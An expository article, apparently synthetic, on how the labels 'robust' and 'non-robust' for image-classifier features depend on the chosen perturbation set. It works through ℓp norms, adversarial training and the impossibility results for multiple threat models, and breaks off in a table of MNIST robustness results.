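# Robust and non-robust features: how the classification depends on the threat model

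## Features, perturbations and threat models

In machine learning, a robust feature is a pattern in the input that still predicts the correct label after someone alters the input to cause a wrong prediction. A non-robust feature also predicts the label on ordinary data, but a small, well-chosen alteration can make it useless or misleading. The distinction comes from research on why tiny changes to an image so often fool classifiers. It only makes sense relative to a threat model, which specifies the changes an adversary may make. For images, a threat model usually consists of a way to measure the size of a change and a maximum size.

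### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) presents the best-known one, made from a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When a faint layer of computed noise was added, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

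The noise came from the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The method changes every value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why a small perturbation can be enough to change a classification. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε·m·n. No input changes by more than ε, but the change in the total grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has many thousands.

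### Three ways to measure a change

The usual measures of a perturbation's size are the ℓp norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation that raises one pixel value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone has size 0.07 in ℓ1, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞.

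The three numbers differ much more on whole images. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most CIFAR-10 research sets the maximum perturbation size, or radius, at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, because shifting every value by 8/255 is allowed only under the ℓ∞ budget, and changing a single value by half its range is allowed only under the ℓ2 budget.

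### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The standard defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses. They first fix the set of allowed perturbations for each input, here written Δ, and then look for model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

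where x is an input, y its label, L the loss and E an average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at the image or at a random point near it, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left Δ, and repeats. The training procedure then updates the model on the altered image with the original label. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. However, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses.

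Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ, so a figure means little without its norm and radius. Attacks give only an upper bound, since a failed attack does not rule out a better one, while mathematical proofs can give a lower bound. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests each model with a fixed set of four attacks. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28% for ℓ∞ at 8/255 and 87.28% for ℓ2 at 0.5. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was 62.12% for ℓ∞ at 4/255.

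Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey were less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.59 percentage points for the ℓ∞ threat model and 3.50 for the ℓ2 threat model. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a model stop using information that helps it classify unaltered images.

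### The definitions of 2019

The terms "robust features" and "non-robust features" come from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see, that models learn these patterns because ordinary training rewards anything predictive, and that adversarial perturbations exploit them.

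Their formal setting has two classes. Pairs (x, y) come from a data distribution D, and the label y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers, shifted and scaled so that over D its mean is zero and its variance is one. How furry an image looks could be a feature. So could some combination of pixels that nobody has a name for.
- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. In words, its value agrees with the label on average, by at least ρ.
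- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0 and a specified perturbation set Δ, if E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that the adversary can force.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

By the last definition, the adversary can push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class. (A feature whose worst case is exactly zero falls between the definitions, a corner case of no practical weight.)

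Δ appears only under the infimum. The usefulness of a feature f depends only on the data and f, while its robustness also depends on Δ, which the researcher chooses.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1, the feature's usefulness is 1. If an adversary can shift its value by at most 0.1, its worst-case usefulness is 0.9 and it is robust. If the adversary can shift it by up to 1.5, its worst-case usefulness is −0.5 and it is non-robust, although the animals and the function are the same.

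The definitions are also very permissive. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called them vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under them, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their framework does not exactly match the intuitive idea, and they put more weight on their experiments.

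### Two altered datasets

If non-robust features are real signals in the data, it should be possible to build one training set that largely excludes them and another in which only they are useful for predicting the labels. Ilyas and colleagues built both sets in experiments that used CIFAR-10 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

The "robustified" set keeps, as far as possible, only what an adversarially trained network uses:

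1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks of ℓ2 size up to 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, without regard to its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the random image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until the network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it responds to x.
4. Store the adjusted image with the label y.

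Because the adjustment starts from a random image, whatever the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in that image, and so should have no connection with y. The researchers could not check this directly; they assumed that the adjustment does not change the ignored features. They then trained a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, with no attacks, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they ran the same procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

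| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data therefore gave a network some robustness, though far less than adversarial training gives. The gap remained when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the construction and attacked the resulting network in ℓ∞. The network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% robust accuracy at radius 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They attribute the gap to ordinary training, which finds non-robust features again even in the robustified images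 because the data do not determine which features a network will use.

To build the opposite dataset, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD on it, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, to make an ordinary network classify it as the target. They then stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label. To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. For example, a picture of a dog is labelled "frog", and only an invisible perturbation connects the image to that label.

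In one version the target class was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every dog received the same wrong label. New networks trained on these images were then tested on the ordinary test set with its true labels, where guessing would score 10%. Accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted targets. On Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class selection from ImageNet, with an ℓ2 radius of 3, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

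The shifted version is the stronger evidence. In these images, a feature that survives any ℓ2 change of 0.5 still indicates the original class, which is consistently the wrong answer. A network that relied on such features would learn to classify dogs as frogs, for example. When the researchers generated the shifted set with an adversarially trained network instead, the new classifier did learn the shifted classes, scoring 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

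### Features or bugs

Later work disputed how much of adversarial vulnerability this account explains. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the randomly labelled set contains some robust features. With that set, a linear classifier restricted to provably robust features reached 23.5% accuracy; with the shifted set, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that are "bugs" of one particular network. Under ℓ∞, they fooled a freshly trained network as intended 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for ordinary PGD, and a classifier trained on them scored 2.5% on the true labels. Crawford and colleagues found both bugs and perturbations that use features in attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with bugs common at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 and almost absent at 8/255.

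Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that such features exist and that fixing bugs will not remove them. That claim has held up, and the terms are still used. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, applies them to medical images.

The objections concern whether the features are real and how much they explain, not the choice of Δ. In the 2019 experiments, Ilyas and colleagues classified features using one norm and one radius per dataset, and they described the features as non-robust under a "human-selected notion of similarity". In their reply to critics, they agreed that ℓp-bounded changes are a very small subset of the changes a model should withstand. A feature can even be robust under one norm and non-robust under another. Which of the features that are robust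 within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 would still be robust under a different Δ?

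## Robustness as a relation between a feature and a set of perturbations

"Robustness depends on the threat model" can mean any of three things:

- Nobody can call a feature robust or non-robust without first specifying Δ.
- Two features can swap verdicts when Δ changes, so that the robust one becomes non-robust and the non-robust one becomes robust.
- For some pairs of perturbation sets, no classifier can be robust to both.

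These claims need different kinds of support. The definition itself requires a Δ. A single example is enough to show that the labels "robust" and "non-robust" can swap. Ruling out every classifier takes a proof that covers all functions of the input. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives such a proof for one simple distribution.

### Why the definition needs a perturbation set

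The definition by Ilyas and colleagues averages the lowest values that an adversary can force, which are undefined until the perturbation set Δ is specified.

Every useful feature is robust under one extreme choice of Δ and non-robust under the other. If the adversary may change nothing, worst-case usefulness equals ordinary usefulness, so every useful feature is robust. If the adversary may replace the input with any other input, every useful feature is non-robust. A useful feature has mean zero and is not constant, so it is positive for some inputs and negative for others. The adversary can therefore always pick an input where the feature has the wrong sign, which makes worst-case usefulness negative.

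### The worst case for a linear feature

For a linear feature, f(x) = w·x, the worst case has a simple formula. Here w is a list of weights, one per input coordinate, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its coordinate. An adversary who adds δ to the input changes y·f(x) from y(w·x) to

y(w·x) + y(w·δ).

Only the second term depends on δ. If the adversary may choose any δ of size at most ε in some norm, the lowest value of that term is −ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. Mathematicians call ‖w‖∗ the dual norm of w. The adversary can cause the same loss on every input, whatever its label, so averaging over the data gives

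worst-case usefulness = E[ y(w·x) ] − ε‖w‖∗.

Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) splits robust usefulness in this way, into a feature's correlation with the label and its "non-robustness". Each linear feature can then be plotted as a point in a plane, as Goh did with features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. By the same formula, worst-case usefulness reaches zero when ε equals the feature's usefulness divided by ‖w‖∗. This value of ε is the robustness radius.

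The dual norm reflects the most damaging way to spend the budget:

- Under ℓ∞, the adversary can shift every coordinate by ε at once. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.
- Under ℓ1, the shifts must add up to at most ε, and the adversary does best to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest weight. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞.
- Under ℓ2, the most damaging change is proportional to the weights, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

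A perturbation of size 1 can change a linear feature with weights 3 and 4 by up to 7 if size is measured in ℓ∞, 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ1. These differences grow when the weight is spread over many coordinates, which makes a feature vulnerable to an ℓ∞ adversary but robust to an ℓ1 adversary.

### Two features that swap verdicts

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced a distribution simple enough to work out the radii by hand. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One coordinate, x0, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

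With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51% of the time. The sum of all 10,000 weak coordinates has a mean of +300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100 within each class, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for x0.

Comparing x0 and the sum as features requires both to have a variance of one. The coordinate x0 already does. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and since its only weight is 1, its dual norm is 1 whichever ℓp norm limits the adversary. The sum has a variance of 100,000, of which 10,000 comes from noise and 90,000 from the gap between the classes. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, about 316, gives a feature with usefulness 0.949 and a weight of 1/316 on each weak coordinate. Its dual norm is 31.6 against an ℓ∞ adversary, 0.316 against ℓ2 and 0.00316 against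 ℓ1.

| Adversary's norm | Robustness radius of x0 | Robustness radius of the sum | Radii at which only x0 is robust | Radii at which only the sum is robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.9 | none |
| ℓ2 | 0.9 | 3 | none | 0.9 to 3 |
| ℓ1 | 0.9 | 300 | none | 0.9 to 300 |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, worst-case usefulness is 0.84 for x0 and −0.95 for the sum. A shift of 0.06 is much smaller than the noise in a weak coordinate, but 10,000 such shifts move the sum by 600, from +300 to −300. At an ℓ1 radius of 2, worst-case usefulness is −1.10 for x0 and 0.94 for the sum, because the perturbation can change x0 from 1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2.

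Tsipras and colleagues considered an ℓ∞ adversary and called the single coordinate robust and the weak ones non-robust. Tramèr and Boneh pointed out that an ℓ1 adversary reverses this classification. The reversal becomes more extreme as d grows. If η stays at 3/√d, the sum's radius in the ℓp norm is 3·d^(1/p − 1/2), which shrinks towards zero for every p above 2 and grows without limit for every p below 2, while the radius of x0 stays at 0.9.

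Classifying a function as robust or non-robust applies only to that function, and other functions of the same coordinates may be classified differently. Each weak coordinate has a radius of 0.03 in every ℓp norm, so an ℓ1 budget of 2 is enough to make it non-robust, but the sum of 10,000 of them has an ℓ1 radius of 300. Robustness can differ even between functions that agree on all the data. The sign of x0 always equals x0 on unaltered inputs, but x0 has a robustness radius of 0.9 and its sign has a radius of 1. The sign's radius is larger because a shift of less than 1 cannot change it.

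### How the spread of the data matters

Scaling features to unit variance makes their robustness depend on how much the data vary. Consider a feature that measures an input's position along one direction, and let σ be the standard deviation of the data in that direction. After scaling, the feature's weights have ℓ2 length 1/σ, so an adversary limited to perturbations of ℓ2 size ε can lower its usefulness by ε/σ. Features are therefore fragile under ℓ2 when the data vary little along their directions.

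Ilyas and colleagues analysed this effect for two classes with normal distributions of the same shape. They traced vulnerability to a mismatch between the ℓ2 norm and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. For a fixed total variance, their adversary does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. As ε grows, adversarial training blends the model's estimate of the spread with an equal spread in all directions, so the model relies less on directions in which the data vary little.

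This mismatch would disappear if the adversary's budget were measured relative to the spread of the data. If C is the covariance matrix of the inputs and the size of δ is √(δᵀC⁻¹δ), every linear feature with unit variance has a dual norm of 1. Its robustness radius then equals its usefulness, which is 0.9 for x0 and 0.949 for the sum. Under that Δ, no linear feature could be both highly useful and unusually fragile.

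### From features to classifiers

A swap of verdicts does not make robustness to both sets impossible, because a classifier can combine features. Tramèr and Boneh proved this with other settings of the same distribution. With 10,000 weak coordinates, their version has η = 0.02, and x0 equals the label with probability 0.977. For each input, the adversary may make either an ℓ∞ change of up to 0.03 or an ℓ1 change of up to 3. The verdicts still swap. With a radius of 0.95 in both norms, x0 is robust only to the ℓ∞ set, and the sum, with radii of 0.02 in ℓ∞ and 200 in ℓ1, is robust only to the ℓ1 set. Now consider a classifier that outputs the sign of the score

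3·sign(x0) + 0.02·(x1 + … + x10,000).

Suppose the label is +1 and x0 is correct. The first term is 3 and the second averages 4, so the score averages 7. The ℓ∞ adversary cannot change the sign of x0 but can lower the sum by 300, which lowers the score by 6. The ℓ1 adversary can flip the sign of x0, which also lowers the score by 6, and the rest of its budget can lower the score by at most another 0.04. Under either attack, the score averages about 1, with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier stays correct on at least 65% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

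The sign function makes this possible because it caps how much the adversary can gain by pushing x0 further. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no linear classifier can beat guessing at these radii. At other radii, such as 2η in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1, no classifier of any kind can be robust to both sets. Whether two threat models are compatible depends on the norms, the radii, and which functions a classifier can compute.

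### What holds for every perturbation set

Enlarging Δ gives the adversary more options, so a feature's worst-case usefulness can fall or stay the same but never rise. A feature that is robust to one set is therefore robust to every subset of it. Within a single norm, the set with the larger radius contains the smaller one, so raising ε can only remove features from the robust group, and two features cannot swap classifications. Their ranking by usefulness can still change. Without an adversary, the sum is more useful than x0 (0.949 against 0.9), but under ℓ∞ perturbations it becomes less useful than x0 at a radius of only 0.0016.

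Inequalities between norms also limit how far verdicts can diverge. For a change δ to n numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1, ‖δ‖2 ≤ √n·‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖1 ≤ √n·‖δ‖2.

A feature's ℓ2 radius is therefore between 1 and √n times its ℓ∞ radius, and its ℓ1 radius is between 1 and √n times its ℓ2 radius. The two features in the example lie at opposite ends of this range. The radius of x0 is the same in all three norms, while the radius of the sum grows by a factor of √10,000 = 100 at each step from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 to ℓ1.

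A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55. Any feature that is robust within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the radius Ilyas and colleagues used, is also robust within an ℓ1 distance of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5/55, or about 2.3/255. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the inequalities guarantee nothing, and whether the feature is robust depends on the feature itself. The guarantee weakens as images get larger. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, √n is about 388, and robustness within an ℓ2 distance of 3 guarantees robustness in ℓ∞ only up to about 2/255.

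A feature can be robust to each of two perturbation sets but not to their union. Suppose that under attack A a feature agrees with the label by 1 on half of the inputs and disagrees by 0.9 on the other half, and under attack B the two halves are swapped. Its worst-case usefulness is 0.05 under either attack alone, but −0.9 if an adversary can choose between the attacks for each input. This does not happen to linear features under ℓp attacks, because the same attack is the more damaging one on every input.

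### Definitions that build in one threat model

Many later papers write a particular perturbation set Δ into the definition, which makes robustness look like a property of the feature alone. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, allow only perturbations up to a fixed ℓ2 size. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses an ℓ∞ limit, such as 4/255. On CIFAR-10, a feature that is robust by the ℓ2 definition at radius 0.5 could be non-robust by the ℓ∞ definition at 4/255, because robustness at that ℓ2 radius guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 2.3/255.

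The definition in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* also depends on a network. It uses the perturbation that most increases a given network's loss, which may not be the one that most damages the feature. The same feature could therefore count as robust with one network and non-robust with another, even with the same norm and radius.

*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2025) also uses a definition with an ℓ∞ limit. Zhang, Wu and Yang call a feature robust if it predicts the label well and moves little under any allowed change. They illustrate this with a digit, calling its colour and size non-robust and its shape robust. The illustration does not fit the definition, because recolouring a digit from pure red to pure green moves two of the three colour values in each of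 its pixels across their full range, about 32 times as far as a limit of 8/255 allows. Under such a limit, a feature that tells red digits from green ones would be very robust. The illustration reflects what people consider irrelevant to a digit's identity rather than how features respond to small changes in pixel values.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) labeled features robust or non-robust in advance, according to signal strength. Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions. Elimadi studied it in small networks that learn to reconstruct lists of 100 numbers. He multiplied 30 of the numbers by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks stopped representing the 70 non-robust numbers and no others.

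Signal strength is a reasonable substitute for an attack in this setting. Each feature is a single coordinate, so a perturbation of a given size is thirty times as large relative to a weak signal as to a strong one, in any ℓp norm. The labels still depend on the adversary being able to shift every coordinate by the same amount. If the budget for each coordinate were proportional to its signal strength, the two groups would be equally fragile.

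### Robustness as a relation with four parts

Philosophers have reached a similar view of robustness in general. In everyday speech, "robust" describes a single thing, such as a person with a strong immune system or a reliable coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this leaves open which conditions the thing must withstand, so nobody can test it. They analyse robustness in machine learning as a relation with four parts:

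- The target is whatever should stay stable.
- The modifier is whatever may change.
- The domain is the range of changes to the modifier that count.
- The tolerance is how much the target may change.

A target is robust to a modifier if no change to the modifier within the domain alters the target by more than the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote apply this definition mainly to the performance of deployed models, but it also fits features. For a feature, the target is its usefulness, the modifier is the input, and the domain is the set of perturbations Δ.

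Whether a feature is robust also depends on the tolerance, meaning how much loss of usefulness is acceptable. Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as robust if any usefulness remains in the worst case, so their definition tolerates the loss of almost all of it. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5, for example, the usefulness of x0 falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so x0 is robust by their definition but not for someone who can accept a loss of at most 0.3. Freiesleben and Grote note that the right tolerance depends on the application, and should be smaller for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

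Their analysis also explains why the exact limits of Δ matter so much. Unlikely conditions have little weight in estimates of uncertainty, but every condition in the domain counts equally toward robustness, so a single rare one can be enough to break it. They argue that a domain that includes everything would make little sense, because a model's performance always drops under some conditions.

The need to specify Δ is just a matter of definition, as a bridge is strong only relative to a load. But neither x0 nor the sum is more robust than the other under both norms, and that does not follow from the definition. Engineers can easily compare bridges under loads of a single kind because such loads form a scale, and a bridge that can carry forty tonnes can also carry thirty. Perturbation sets do not form a scale. The choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 is more like the choice between weight and wind, since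 one bridge may withstand heavier traffic and another a stronger storm, with neither stronger overall.

Although robustness depends on Δ, some choices of Δ are better than others. Tsipras and colleagues treat the "right" Δ as a domain-specific question, and Freiesleben and Grote say the choice depends on which changes might occur and which worst case needs a guarantee. General results are also still possible. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, for instance, Hornischer (2026) looks for limitations that apply to any reasonable, precise definition of robustness.

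The worked example shows that the classifications of two features can swap, but not how often this happens in real images. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that distributions like this one are much simpler than real data, but they suspect that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with some of the same properties. The example is also extreme, since no single pixel predicts the content of a photograph as reliably as x0 predicts the label. Most features of photographs probably lie somewhere between x0 and the sum, with their weight spread over some of the pixels, and the choice of norm would matter less for them.

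## Proofs that some perturbation types demand different features

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can withstand certain pairs of attacks on the distribution from the worked example, which has one reliable coordinate, x0, and d weak coordinates with mean ηy.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive if every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the threshold is one half, the error rate of random guessing. With ten classes, the threshold would be 10%, but guessing has an error rate of 90%, so the definition suits only two-class problems. An adversary who picks the more damaging attack for each input causes at least as much error as the average of the two attacks.

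Their Theorem 1 states that ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2 are mutually exclusive for this distribution. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.06, and three simple classifiers have these error rates:

| Classifier | Error, ℓ∞ 0.06 | Error, ℓ1 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x0 | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak coordinates | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
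| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The proof needs only one attack of each type. The ℓ∞ attack shifts every weak coordinate by 2η against the label, so that the weak coordinates look exactly like those of the other class. The ℓ1 attack replaces x0 with −x0, a change of size 2, and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

Inputs labelled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs labelled −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both groups, x0 is usually +1 and the weak coordinates have mean −η, so no function of the input can tell the groups apart. If a classifier outputs +1 on a share p of such inputs, it is correct on a share p of the first group and 1 − p of the second.

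The remaining attacked inputs mirror these: x0 is usually −1 and the weak coordinates have mean +η. If the classifier answers +1 on a share q of them, then

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack = ½(1 + p − q),

accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = ½(1 + q − p).

The two accuracies add up to 1, so the average error is exactly one half. Stronger attacks within the same radii can only raise it. The argument applies to any classifier, so neither a larger network nor more training data would bring the average error below one half.

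The same reasoning applies whenever an adversary can turn examples of two classes into the same input, because every classifier must then get one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) turned this into a general method in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. They used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to find the smallest error that any classifier can achieve when an adversary may move each example within a given neighbourhood.

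### Other pairs of norms

Tramèr and Boneh extend the theorem to dual norms ℓp and ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p < 2. Reversing x0 takes a change of size 2 in any norm. Reversing all the weak coordinates takes a change of ℓq size 2η·d^(1/q). This size shrinks towards zero as d grows, as does the sum's robustness radius. With the numbers above, reversing the weak coordinates takes a change of size 0.6 in ℓ4 but 60 in its dual, ℓ4/3.

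The proof also works for norms that are not dual, because it only needs the two perturbation sets to contain the two changes it uses. Changing x0 to −x0 also has ℓ2 size 2, so perturbations of ℓ∞ radius 0.06 and ℓ2 radius 2 are also mutually exclusive, although a classifier can be robust to either one alone. The sign of x0 is right 95% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack, and the sign of the sum is right 84% of the time under the ℓ2 attack. Tramèr and Boneh also prove a slightly weaker bound for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts.

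Two compatible perturbation sets can become incompatible if the adversary can mix them. Tramèr and Boneh's non-linear classifier beats guessing at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η and an ℓ1 radius of 3 only if the adversary must choose one attack or the other. An adversary who can use two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius and one third of the ℓ1 radius on the same input can shift every weak coordinate by η and x0 by 1. Every coordinate then has mean zero regardless of the label, and no classifier can beat guessing. Mixing gives no advantage against a linear classifier, because the damage from a mixture is a weighted average of the damage from each attack alone.

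### Two concentric spheres

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer changes. In their example, one class lies on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. For each norm, they define the "decision axis" as the set of points equally far from both classes in that norm. They prove that the ℓ∞ axis comes closer to the data, in ℓ2 distance, than the ℓ2 axis does, by a factor of order 1/√d.

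Suppose that the inputs have 784 coordinates and that the spheres have radii 1 and 3. The ℓ2 axis is the sphere of radius 2, which is at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from both classes. To find a point on the ℓ∞ axis, start at the top of the inner sphere, (0, …, 0, 1), and place a cube on it with sides of length 2Δ. All points within ℓ∞ distance Δ of the cube's centre lie inside the cube, so if its upper corners just touch the outer sphere, the centre is equally far from both spheres. A corner has coordinates (Δ, …, Δ, 1 + 2Δ), and its length must be 3:

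783Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9, which gives Δ ≈ 0.098.

The centre of the cube is directly above the top of the inner sphere, so its ℓ2 distance from that point is also 0.098. An ℓ2 adversary who starts there can cross the ℓ∞ axis with about a tenth of the change needed to cross the ℓ2 axis. With 78,400 coordinates, Δ falls to about 0.010.

The spheres do not establish Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's conclusion that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. Under their definition, a boundary's robustness is the smallest change that takes any data point to it, and by that measure the sphere of radius 2 is optimal under ℓ∞ as well. A change of ℓ∞ size ε has ℓ2 size at most 28ε, since √784 = 28, so reaching the sphere of radius 2 takes an ℓ∞ change of at least 1/28. No boundary can do better, because the point on the inner sphere with all coordinates equal to 1/28 and the point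 on the outer sphere with all coordinates equal to 3/28 are only 2/28 apart in ℓ∞, and any boundary between them must come within 1/28 of one of them.

The ℓ∞ axis is therefore one of several boundaries with the best possible ℓ∞ robustness, but its ℓ2 robustness is poor. Training may still produce a similar boundary. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on concentric spheres with a loss designed for provable ℓ∞ robustness, the networks became less robust to ℓ2 attacks as the dimension rose.

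Their conclusion does hold for other data, such as two points, with (0, 0) in one class and (1, 0.5) in the other. The points are 1.118 apart in ℓ2 and 1 apart in ℓ∞, so the best achievable radii, taken separately, are 0.559 and 0.5. But (0.52, 0.05) is within 0.559 of the first point in ℓ2 and within 0.5 of the second in ℓ∞, so no classifier can achieve both radii. Reducing both radii by 6% removes the conflict, so a boundary can fall short of the optimum in each norm and still be robust enough in both.

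### Did the MNIST model overfit?

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used their theorem to defend a well-known network against criticism. Mądry and colleagues had trained the network to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked this network under other norms and wrote that it "overfits" on ℓ∞.

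Schott and colleagues also built two models. The first, ABS (short for "analysis by synthesis"), learns to generate images of each digit and assigns a new image to the digit whose generator best accounts for it. The second, Binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white. The table gives accuracy against the strongest combination of attacks they tried. The ℓ0 measure counts changed pixels.

| Model | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ0 12 |
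|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with black-or-white inputs | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

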